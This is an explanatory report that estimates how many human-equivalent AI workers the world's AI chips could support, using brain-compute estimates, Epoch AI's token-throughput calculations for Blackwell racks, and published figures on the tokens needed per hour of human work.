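An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is also a widely used estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. If each H100-equivalent (H100e) ran one worker, the 97 million to 115 million H100e that could be running AI workers at the end of 2028 would support about 100 million workers. But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, and even a correct one would be a poor measure of how much computing today's AI needs to do a day's work.

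The brain figure comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do any mental task a person can do, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

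An amount of compute can be enough without being necessary, as Carlsmith illustrates with a bridge. If the only bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks, you can be confident that 100,000 bricks are enough to build one. A better design might need far fewer, but you can't tell how many by studying the old bridge.

### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on how brain cells communicate. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which send each other electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the connection between two neurons, it makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to send a spike itself. The estimate multiplies the number of synapses by how often spikes reach them and by the computing needed to reproduce the effect of each spike. The middle column uses a value from the middle of each of Carlsmith's ranges.

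| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 3 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | about 10^15 | 10^17 |

Many earlier estimates assumed that each neuron spikes around 100 times per second, but the brain doesn't have the energy for that. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

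The low figure of one FLOP per spike is based on a model in which each spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes a single addition. Dario Amodei suggested this model while advising Open Philanthropy. The high figure includes 40 FLOP for modeling how a synapse's channels open and close over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for other complications.

A model of the brain must also work out when each neuron fires. This takes 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on how detailed the model is, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Learning might take about as much compute again. Including both would roughly triple the total, but Carlsmith considered that too small a change to matter when the range already covers a factor of 10,000. He also doubted that the brain's other cells would add much, because there are about as many of them as neurons and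 they use far less energy.

The total could be much higher if counting spikes is the wrong approach. A simulation that updated every synapse 1,000 times a second, whether or not a spike had arrived, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Beniaguev and colleagues found in 2020 that they needed a large artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of one neuron. If every neuron needed a network that large, simulating the whole brain would take 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this result little weight, partly because a smaller network might turn out to work.

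The total could also be below 10^13. Neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to use many of them to do one job. About ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons, so modeling every cell may be unnecessary. Carlsmith found the reasons for lower numbers more convincing than those for higher ones, though he acknowledged that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned the same way.

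### Other ways to estimate it

Carlsmith also considered estimates that don't depend on counting spikes.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Retina, from the work of detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy use | At most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
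| Communication, compared with one chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The retina and image recognition estimates start with the computing needed for a job that computers can already do and scale it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations per second to detect edges and motion. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether you compare weight, energy use or number of cells. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its signals more fully use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec estimated.

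Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), bases one estimate on a program that needs 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, which would take the program 10^10 FLOP/s. If fully human performance needs 100 times as much, and the task uses 1% of the brain's visual area, which is 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain, then matching the whole brain would take 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the inputs for these two assumptions "very made-up".

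The energy estimate uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so at body temperature it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If one FLOP can replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain. A computer can in theory do useful work while erasing very few bits, so this isn't a strict limit. Carlsmith finds it more persuasive that the brain's known processes use far more energy than the minimum. If every useful operation takes at least one molecule of ATP, the chemical that powers cells, the limit falls to about 10^20 FLOP/s.

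The communication estimates assume that a system probably doesn't calculate much faster than its data can arrive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano roughly estimated that nearby neurons exchange 10^11 bytes per second in total. Nvidia's older V100 chip moves ten times as much data to and from its memory and does 10^14 FLOP/s, so the brain might do no more than 10^14 FLOP/s. But the research group AI Impacts applied similar reasoning to supercomputers and got an estimate at least 100 times as high. Carlsmith hadn't checked either calculation and gave them little weight.

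These estimates rule out very little below 10^20. They make 10^15 a reasonable middle guess, but their rough agreement is weak evidence because most depend on judgements about which details of the brain matter.

### The case for 10^14

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on the computing power needed to run a future AI that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, once engineers have spent a few years making it efficient. If that is right, one H100 could do the work of at least ten brains.

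Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's spike count but lowers its upper end to 10^14 per second, and thinks one FLOP per spike is plenty. In one model of the brain's cortex, the important steps are simple tests of whether several signals arrive together. These tests may take less than one FLOP per spike.

An engineer who understood how the brain solves a problem could also write a program that does the same thing without imitating neurons. Byrnes compares this to running old video games on a modern computer. A nearly perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a console that ran at about 3 megahertz, needed a PC running at 3 gigahertz. Ordinary PCs of the 1990s could play the same games at 25 megahertz, because their software skipped details that made no difference to the player. Byrnes guesses that skipping unnecessary detail could reduce the computation needed to match the brain by a factor of 100.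 Byrnes doesn't justify that number, but the estimate of 10^14 doesn't depend on it.

One objection is that this estimate leaves too little computation for learning. A rival estimate allows 1,000 FLOP/s for each synapse, or 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, because slow chemical changes inside neurons may be doing complicated work all the time. That estimate would be much lower for a brain that only used what it had already learned. Today's AI models do nearly all their learning in training, so the objection applies mainly to future AI workers that keep learning on the job.

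Another objection is that AI chips reach their top speed only when they multiply large blocks of numbers with few zeros. Each neuron connects to only a small fraction of the others, so a block representing the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Multiplying the whole block, zeros included, could take 10^17 FLOP/s. This is a good reason not to expect an H100 to simulate a brain, but an AI doesn't need the brain's wiring to do the same work.

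When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate from 108 forecasters on Metaculus was that an AI matching humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after the first such AI appears. That is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure. The disagreement is mostly about how efficient future software will be, which neuroscience alone can't settle.

### The chip and the brain side by side

Nvidia lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. This is twice the figure used so far because it assumes the chip skips half the multiplications, which it can do only when enough of the model's numbers are zero. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that speeds are half as high without this shortcut.

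| | H100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Memory | 80 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes to 1,000 terabytes |
| Data movement | 3.35 terabytes per second to and from memory | About 0.1 terabytes per second between nearby neurons |
| Power | Up to 700 watts | About 20 watts |

The comparison also depends on the numerical precision at which the chip's speed is measured. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers are precise enough to represent what happens at a synapse. If so, an H100 matches two brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, rather than one.

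Memory is much harder to compare. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes, as much as 1,250 to 12,500 H100s. Byrnes puts the brain's useful contents at no more than about 10 gigabytes, one-eighth of an H100's memory. Byrnes reasons that perhaps a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in a language model, and that a language model needs only about 10^10 bits to store it. Ten gigabytes would also be enough to store 100 bits every second for 25 years. Critics reply that the brain may need its extra synapses to think efficiently, even if they store little extra information.

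### Why one chip isn't one worker

At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would equal 20 million brains. Across Carlsmith's range, the same chips would equal 2 billion brains at 10^13 FLOP/s and 200,000 at 10^17.

Even if 10^15 is exactly right, the figure of 20 million workers needs two corrections. The chips do far less inference than their maximum, which lowers the number, but AI can work without sleeping, which raises it. This table makes both corrections, assuming half of the running chips were used for inference, at 20% utilisation.

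| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| H100e sold by the end of 2025, at one brain each | 20 million brains |
| Already running, if installation takes one quarter | 16 million |
| Half used for inference | 8 million |
| 20% utilisation | 1.6 million |
| Working all week instead of 40 hours | 6.7 million workers |

The corrected worldwide total is slightly below the 7 million workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's chips alone. Epoch AI got its figure by comparing the number of tokens OpenAI's models produced with the number a person's work would take.

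Epoch AI also used the human brain's computing power to estimate the number of OpenAI's AI workers. It estimated that the company's inference chips did about 10^25 FLOP a day, after allowing for utilisation. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use almost 10^20 FLOP a day, so the chips could support about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI says its token-based estimate of 7 million is around 500 times larger, but it is only 70 times larger.

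Working hours explain part of the remaining difference. Epoch AI's 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, while the 100,000 brains run 24 hours a day. If each brain covered three shifts, they would do the work of 300,000 people, and the gap would shrink to a little over 20 times. Epoch AI's estimate therefore implies that an AI worker uses about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s while working, a twentieth of the brain figure.

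The token count covers only tasks that AI can already do, so this comparison doesn't show that language models are 20 times more efficient than brains. A specialised machine can need very little computing power for the right task. A pocket calculator, for example, has a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power but multiplies faster than any person. The 10^15 figure covers everything the brain does, including seeing, moving and keeping balance as well as writing a report.

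A language model's computing needs also vary with the task. At 10^12 FLOP per token, a chip doing 10^15 useful FLOP/s would produce 1,000 tokens per second. That output could match the work of many people if the model gets the task right quickly, or less than one person's if it uses most of its tokens on mistakes. A comparison with the brain could not have predicted Epoch AI's observation that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest.

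### What the brain figure can tell us

The brain shows that human-level work is physically possible on 20 watts. If Carlsmith is right, it is also possible with about as much arithmetic as one H100 can do, though perhaps with far more memory. An AI worker that needed 100 H100s would then be a sign of inefficient software, and later versions could in principle need far fewer.

Over much of the plausible range of estimates for the brain's computing power, the world's AI chips could run a large AI workforce. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, 100 H100s running at full speed would have enough computing power for one human-level worker, and all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could support 200,000. Hardware would rule out a large AI workforce only near the top of the range, and only if AI's methods were no more efficient than the brain's. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the same chips could run 20 workers.

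We can't use the brain figure to predict when anyone will write the software. In 2020, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, enough for 400 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but nobody had a program that could use it to do everything one person can.

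## How many tokens can the world's chips produce?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought enough Nvidia Blackwell chips to produce about 20 billion tokens a second when running a large open model (one that anyone can download and run) on fairly short requests. The same chips could produce only about 500 million tokens a second when each request includes the long history that an AI agent builds up as it works. They would produce even fewer with the leading developers' own models, which are probably larger.

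These figures come from Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), which calculates how fast chips can serve a model instead of assuming a utilisation rate. The calculation treats every chip sold as installed and busy serving users, so the chips' real output was much lower.

### Reading the request and writing the reply

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the input, which includes the user's question and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation. It can process all the input tokens at the same time. For each token, it stores numbers called keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to process that token again.

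During decode, the model generates its reply one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the KV cache for the whole conversation.

During prefill, the chips load the parameters once and use them on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast they run. During decode, they load the same parameters to produce just one token per user, so they spend most of their time waiting for data. The limit is then memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

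Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that whichever takes longer determines the total:

**Time = max(compute time, bandwidth time)**

Compute time is the number of operations divided by the chips' FLOP/s. Bandwidth time is the number of bytes to move divided by the memory bandwidth.

### The calculation for one rack

Epoch AI uses Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. In May 2026, it was the most capable open model on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Kimi K2.6 is a mixture of experts, which means it contains many smaller networks and sends each token through just a few. So it uses only 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for any one token.

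The hardware is a rack of 72 GB200 chips. Together they do 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and move 576 terabytes a second to and from memory.

Each active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token. The model also compares each token with all the earlier ones, a step called attention.

**FLOP per token = 2 × active parameters + attention FLOP**

**Attention FLOP = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers**

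The layers are the successive stages of the network, and the heads are separate comparisons that each layer makes in parallel. For a given model, only the context length changes, so a token with twice as much text before it needs twice as much attention computation.

Kimi K2.6's active parameters take 64 billion FLOP per token, so reading 8,000 tokens takes about 5 × 10^14 FLOP, or 0.7 milliseconds on the rack. Attention brings the total to about 1 millisecond per request. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes at half a byte each and take 0.9 milliseconds to load, but the rack can load them once and then read hundreds of users' requests.

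Writing is different because the rack has to load the parameters again for every token:

**Decode bandwidth time = output tokens × (parameter bytes + cache bytes per user × users) ÷ memory bandwidth**

For a reply of 1,000 tokens, loading the parameters takes 868 milliseconds in total, however many users share the rack. Reading one user's cache, which is about 280 megabytes, adds only 0.5 milliseconds over the whole reply. The arithmetic for the reply also takes about 0.5 milliseconds per user. (Epoch AI gives 0.3 at one point, but uses 0.5 in its final formula.)

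### Getting more from the same rack

Since loading the parameters takes so long, companies serve many users together, called batching. The rack loads the parameters once and produces the next token for everyone in the batch.

A technique called chunked prefill saves more time. While the rack writes replies for one batch, its arithmetic units are mostly idle, so it can use them to read the next batch's requests a piece at a time. The time for a batch is then the larger of all the arithmetic and all the data movement. With 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, this gives:

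**Time per batch = max(1.5 ms × users, 869 ms + 0.5 ms × users)**

**Output tokens per second = output tokens per user × users ÷ time per batch**

| Users sharing the rack | Time per batch | Tokens per second from the rack | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 | 667,000 | 330 |

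Up to about 870 users, each extra user increases the rack's total output and barely slows replies to the others. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully used, so extra users slow everyone's replies without increasing total output.

Some companies run prefill and decode on separate chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) lists this among the choices that change how much arithmetic a system needs for each byte it moves, and so make it hard to design one chip that suits every model and task.

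Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the rack has to load the parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each correct guess saves the large model a pass. The best versions triple decoding speed at a given batch size but don't speed up reading the input, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding helps only while memory is the limit, because checking guesses takes extra arithmetic.

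The trade-off between total output and speed is sharper in real systems than in the table. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* reports tests of these models on GB200s. At 64 tokens per second for each user, the system could serve about 1,200 users at once, at a cost of 6 cents per million tokens. At 141 tokens per second, it could serve only 27, and the cost rose to 70 cents. Epoch AI requires 35 tokens per second for each user, roughly the speed of popular services. A company that wanted its AI workers to run several times faster than that would get far fewer tokens from the same chips.

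### Correcting the theory with real runs

The formulas leave out many delays, such as the time chips spend passing data to each other. Epoch AI corrected for these using 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design as K2.6, from SemiAnalysis' public collection of benchmarks. It looked for the values of three unknowns that best matched the measured speeds:

- The chips achieve 65% of their maximum arithmetic speed.
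- They achieve 30% of their maximum memory bandwidth. This figure is low partly because it includes the time spent moving data between chips.
- Each step of decode has a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds.

With these corrections, the estimate for one GB200 rack falls from about 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000.

The correction may be too small. On average, the uncorrected formulas overestimated the speed of the test runs by a factor of five. Epoch AI argues that the error shrinks as output rises, but even the largest test run used much less than a full rack. If the uncorrected formulas also overestimated the speed of full racks by a factor of five, each rack would produce about 130,000 tokens per second, a third of the corrected estimate.

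### From one rack to the world

By the end of 2025, companies had bought 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million of the faster GB300s, enough for about 48,000 racks. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of their output, with two columns calculated from those estimates.

| Tokens in and out per request | Output tokens per second | Input and output together | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 180 billion | 27% |
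| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 156 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 500 million | 65 billion | 10% |

Utilisation here means the share of the racks' peak 4-bit speed used to process tokens, counting only 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. All three values fall within the 5% to 30% range that Epoch AI assumed when it estimated the number of OpenAI's AI workers.

These racks held about 40% of the world's AI computing power and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth share comes from 48,000 racks at 576 terabytes per second each, or 28 million terabytes per second, compared with Epoch AI's total of 70 million for all AI chips shipped since 2022. All the world's chips could therefore produce at most about 2.5 times as many tokens as the table shows, or 50 billion per second for the shortest requests. The true figure is lower because most older chips can't calculate with 4-bit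 numbers, and their owners usually connect them in much smaller groups.

Actual use is far below these limits. Epoch AI reports an estimate from the research newsletter Exponential View that all AI providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, including input. The Blackwell racks alone could process 36 times as many tokens in short requests. Yet Anthropic was already limiting its customers' use at busy times.

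The gap is partly explained by idle chips and other uses. Only 60% to 80% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running, and perhaps half of those were serving users. The remaining gap is still more than a factor of ten. Longer requests, larger models and quiet hours probably account for much of it, but a gap this large is also a reason to suspect that the estimates are too high.

### Why long context is so expensive

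Output falls 40-fold between the shortest and longest requests in the table, mostly because the chips have to process more input. With 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, they process nine tokens for each one they generate. Raising the input to 128,000 tokens increases that to 129, which alone would cut output by a factor of 14.

The remaining factor of nearly three comes from attention. An input 16 times as long has 16 times as many tokens, and the model compares each with 16 times as much earlier text, so attention takes 256 times as much arithmetic. At 8,000 tokens, attention takes roughly 0.3 milliseconds of the rack's time per request, and the parameters take 0.7. At 128,000 tokens, attention would take about 75 milliseconds and the parameters 11. Attention therefore takes most of the rack's time on long inputs, though these rounded numbers somewhat overstate the fall in output.

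Long inputs also make batching less useful. With 25,000 input tokens, the arithmetic units are fully busy once 130 users share the rack, compared with 869 users at 8,000 tokens.

This matters for AI workers because agents have very long inputs. Each time an agent runs a command or opens a file, the result is added to the context for its next step. Epoch AI chose 25,000 tokens to represent an average request from a coding agent, and 128,000 to represent a long session. More recent data suggest that the longer figure is typical. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, agreed to share. The median request had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

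### Agents don't start from the beginning each time

Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the model processes all 128,000 tokens before it generates any output. Real agents send many requests in a row, and most of the input is the same each time. If the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous request, the model only has to process the new tokens.

Caching can greatly reduce the number of input tokens the model has to read. In the twentieth request of an example session from SemiAnalysis, the model takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390. Over the whole session, 92.6% of the input comes from the cache. At that rate, the model would have to read about 9,500 tokens of a 128,000-token input, not many more than in the 8,000-token case.

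But the chips still have to read the whole cache for every step of the reply, so memory bandwidth again limits output. With 128,000 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6's cache is about 4.5 gigabytes per user. At 30% of its maximum bandwidth, a rack can read a cache of that size about 38,000 times per second. If each read yields one token, the 48,000 racks could produce about 1.8 billion tokens per second.

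Speculative decoding would raise that number because it can produce several tokens from one reading. Loading the parameters and processing the new input would lower it. A reasonable guess is 2 billion tokens per second, four times Epoch AI's estimate for requests of this length.

To get this benefit, providers have to store a lot of data. After loading the model's parameters, a GB200 rack has room for about 2,900 caches of 4.5 gigabytes each, and an agent's cache takes up space even while the agent waits for a program to finish. SemiAnalysis explains that providers move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives, and have to send each new request to chips that can get its cache quickly. If they don't, the model has to read everything again.

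Benchmarks have begun to test this kind of work directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes one that replays real coding sessions and keeps every simulated agent active throughout the test. Nvidia reports that in the first round, which used the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 racks ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s. Nvidia publicises its best result, but the gap is similar to the one Patel described between Blackwell and Hopper.

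### What the choice of model hides

Kimi K2.6 takes little compute to run partly because it uses few of its parameters for each token. The hypothetical model at the start of this report uses 500 billion, so it would need 16 times as much arithmetic per token, not counting attention.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their models, but prices give a clue. In May 2026, OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot sells at close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost almost four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. If the whole difference comes from chip time, the Blackwell racks running GPT-5.5 on short requests could produce about 5 billion tokens per second, instead of 20 billion.

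The models also differ in ability. Kimi K2.6 scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as GPT-5 in August 2025 and eight points below GPT-5.5. The gap has since widened, as Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The same chips will therefore produce fewer tokens for work that only the best models can do than the Kimi estimates suggest.

Another Epoch AI study suggests that the difference could be much larger than fourfold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on the chips that memory makers' output from 2025 through 2027 would allow. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 1.9 billion could run. With the most capable models, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents run around the clock, that is only about 33 million to 167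 million running at once. The DeepSeek figure is 11 to 57 times as large.

Token output depends on a model's attention design as well as its size. Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in a compressed form, which greatly reduces the data the chips have to move but makes attention take three or four times as much arithmetic during decode. A closed model with a better design could lose much less output at long context than Kimi K2.6 does, even if it had more parameters.

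### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce, with model size and context length held fixed, grows about 3.4-fold a year. Total computing power had been growing at that rate, and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold a year. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two limits how fast token production can grow. Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than both computing power and bandwidth.

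The bandwidth figure comes from multiplying the number of each chip shipped by its memory bandwidth. The hardest part is separating H100s from H200s, which have faster memory, because Nvidia reports their sales together. Epoch AI modelled the changeover by fitting a curve to six data points, some of which were its own judgements based on industry reports. For example, it assumed that H200s were about 5% of Hopper shipments in the second quarter of 2024, when mass production was just starting, and about 85% in early 2025. Its 90% range for bandwidth growth is 4.0 to 4.5 times a year.

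If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, it would grow 39-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028. In the middle estimate, the stock of chips, measured in H100e, grows only 15-fold over that period, or about 2.5-fold a year. For capacity to grow 39-fold, the number of tokens each H100e produces would also have to grow almost 1.4-fold a year.

Chips recently did better than that. By Li's figures, the capacity to run agents on each H100e rose by almost 1.8 times in a year. But much of that gain probably came from Blackwell racks replacing Hopper servers, and the estimates for Kimi K2.6 already assume Blackwell racks. Rubin and its successors would have to improve memory and the links between chips by a similar amount. If they improve only in arithmetic, growth in tokens will be closer to 15-fold, or less for agents whose speed depends on memory.

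## How many tokens does one AI worker need?

On tasks that AI can already do, an H100-equivalent (H100e) running a 2025 model could do the work of about two people at a time, with a reasonable range of 0.3 to 8. If the chip ran all week, it could do as much of this work as about eight people working 40 hours each. Published estimates vary even more, mainly because they use different figures for the number of tokens needed to replace an hour of human work.

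### Epoch AI's 7 million workers

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI's chips in 2025 is the most detailed. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models handled each day by the number one worker would need.

Epoch AI estimated the daily token total in two ways. One divides OpenAI's daily inference capacity by the computation GPT-5, its main model at the time, needed per token. OpenAI's 480,000 H100e for inference could do roughly 10^25 FLOP a day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day after rounding.

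The other way to estimate OpenAI's daily tokens is from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, which is 16 trillion tokens if each message takes an assumed 4,000. Software that connects directly to OpenAI's models might add a quarter, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed over 30 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, so Epoch AI's figure is at least plausible.

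Epoch AI first estimated the tokens one worker needs from the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words a minute without giving a source. That is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day.

It then used software tasks from METR, a research group that tests what AI models can do. METR records how long each task takes a person. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

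| Basis | Tokens per worker per day | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million |
| METR's tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR's tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 2.7 million (implied) | 7 million |

The combined median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the thinking-speed figure hardly affects it. That seems right, because a token of GPT-5's output may not be worth the same as a token of human thought, while METR's tasks at least compare the AI and the person on the same work.

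Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of AI workers runs from 400,000 to 300 million. Each worker would use almost 50 million tokens a day at the low end of that range and about 63,000 at the high end.

### Workers per chip

Other estimates start from prices, electricity or chip speed. We can compare them by the number of AI workers that each implies one H100e could run at once when used for inference. Epoch AI's 7 million AI workers each work eight hours a day, so about 2.3 million would be working at any moment. Spread over 480,000 H100e, that is 4.9 per H100e.

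| Estimate | Workers at once per H100e | 40-hour workers per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, thinking speed only | 55 | 230 |
| Epoch AI, combined median | 4.9 | 20 |
| Epoch AI, 90% interval | 0.3 to 210 | 1 to 875 |
| Milkweed | 2 | 8 |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 1.9 | 8 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | 0.3 to 1.1 | 1 to 5 |

Even excluding the thinking-speed figure and the interval, the highest estimate is almost 20 times the lowest. The brain-based count is lower still, at 0.2 workers per chip with 20% utilisation.

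Milkweed's figure of half an hour on an H100 for each hour of expert work is based on prices. In METR's study, AI models did about as much work for $80 as humans did in 13 hours, or roughly $6 for each hour of human labour. Milkweed took this to be half the price of an hour on an H100 from Amazon's cloud, which implies a price of about $12 an hour.

AI companies have since rented H100s for no more than about $2.40 an hour under long contracts. At that price, $6 pays for 2.5 hours on the chip, so one H100 would support 0.4 workers. But part of the $6 was the AI company's profit. If half was profit, as Epoch AI guesses for OpenAI's prices, one H100 would support 0.8 workers.

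The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* assumes that a worker generates 100 tokens a second, or 2.9 million in an eight-hour day. This is close to Epoch AI's implied 2.7 million, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. The 100 is based on how fast leading models generate text, and a model could run at that speed all day without finishing a day's work. The post also assumes that processing input takes almost no computing resources, which ignores the memory bandwidth that long histories take up.

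Dwarkesh Patel's rule of a million white-collar workers per gigawatt, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, is the least certain estimate because he gave no derivation. A gigawatt powered about 0.9 million H100e in 2025, or 1.1 workers per H100e if all million work at once. If he meant a million people working ordinary hours, only about 0.3 workers per H100e would be working at any moment.

A rule stated per gigawatt also goes out of date quickly. A gigawatt of Rubin chips might supply 2.8 million H100e. Keeping the rule at a million workers per gigawatt would then mean that each worker needed three times as much computing as in 2025.

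### What heavy users consume

By 2026, some employees were using as many tokens as these estimates assign to an AI worker. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion input and output tokens in one month. Epoch AI assumed 25 input tokens for every output token and estimated about 1 million output tokens per employee per day.

Some software engineers at Apple could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI. Epoch AI calculated that this would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6. Epoch assumed the same ratio of input to output, with 80% of the input at the discounted price for text the model has already processed. The $300 is a limit, so the average engineer presumably used less.

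These figures count tokens used to help a person rather than replace one. To convert them into tokens per AI worker, we would need to know how much more the person got done. If a million tokens a day made an employee 10% more productive, replacing a whole employee would take 10 million a day. If they doubled the employee's output, a million would be enough. We can't tell from either company's token count which case is closer to the truth.

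The output figures also depend heavily on the assumed ratio of input to output tokens. If Meta's use looked like the median request in SemiAnalysis' coding sessions, which had about 320 input tokens for every output token, each employee would have generated only about 73,000 output tokens a day.

### Longer tasks

Many of METR's tasks take a person minutes or a few hours, but real jobs include projects that take weeks. If AI needs more tokens per hour of human work on longer projects, the same chips will support fewer AI workers.

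In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found some evidence for this in METR's data. He calculated that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. He warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from an older model's prices, so the true costs might be several times lower.

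A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, disputes Ord's method. Ord used the spending limit a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and that limit has to be high enough for the most expensive tasks. Dividing it by the length of a much shorter task overstates the hourly cost. The post reports that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Even at GPT-5's output price of $10 per million tokens, that would buy 129,000 tokens, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

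The post also found that successful runs on longer tasks didn't cost more relative to human labour. It says this is partly because models mostly succeed on the long tasks that happen to be cheap. The cost of individual runs is still the better measure for counting workers, since a company can stop an agent that is spending too much, but the cost of failed runs then has to be added.

Newer tests use much longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 software projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a spreadsheet program or rewriting a large existing program in another language. The 1,300 attempts averaged 27.2 million tokens each, and the largest used 877 million. Dividing the average by 40 to 400 hours gives 68,000 to 680,000 tokens per hour of human work, slightly below the range from METR's tasks.

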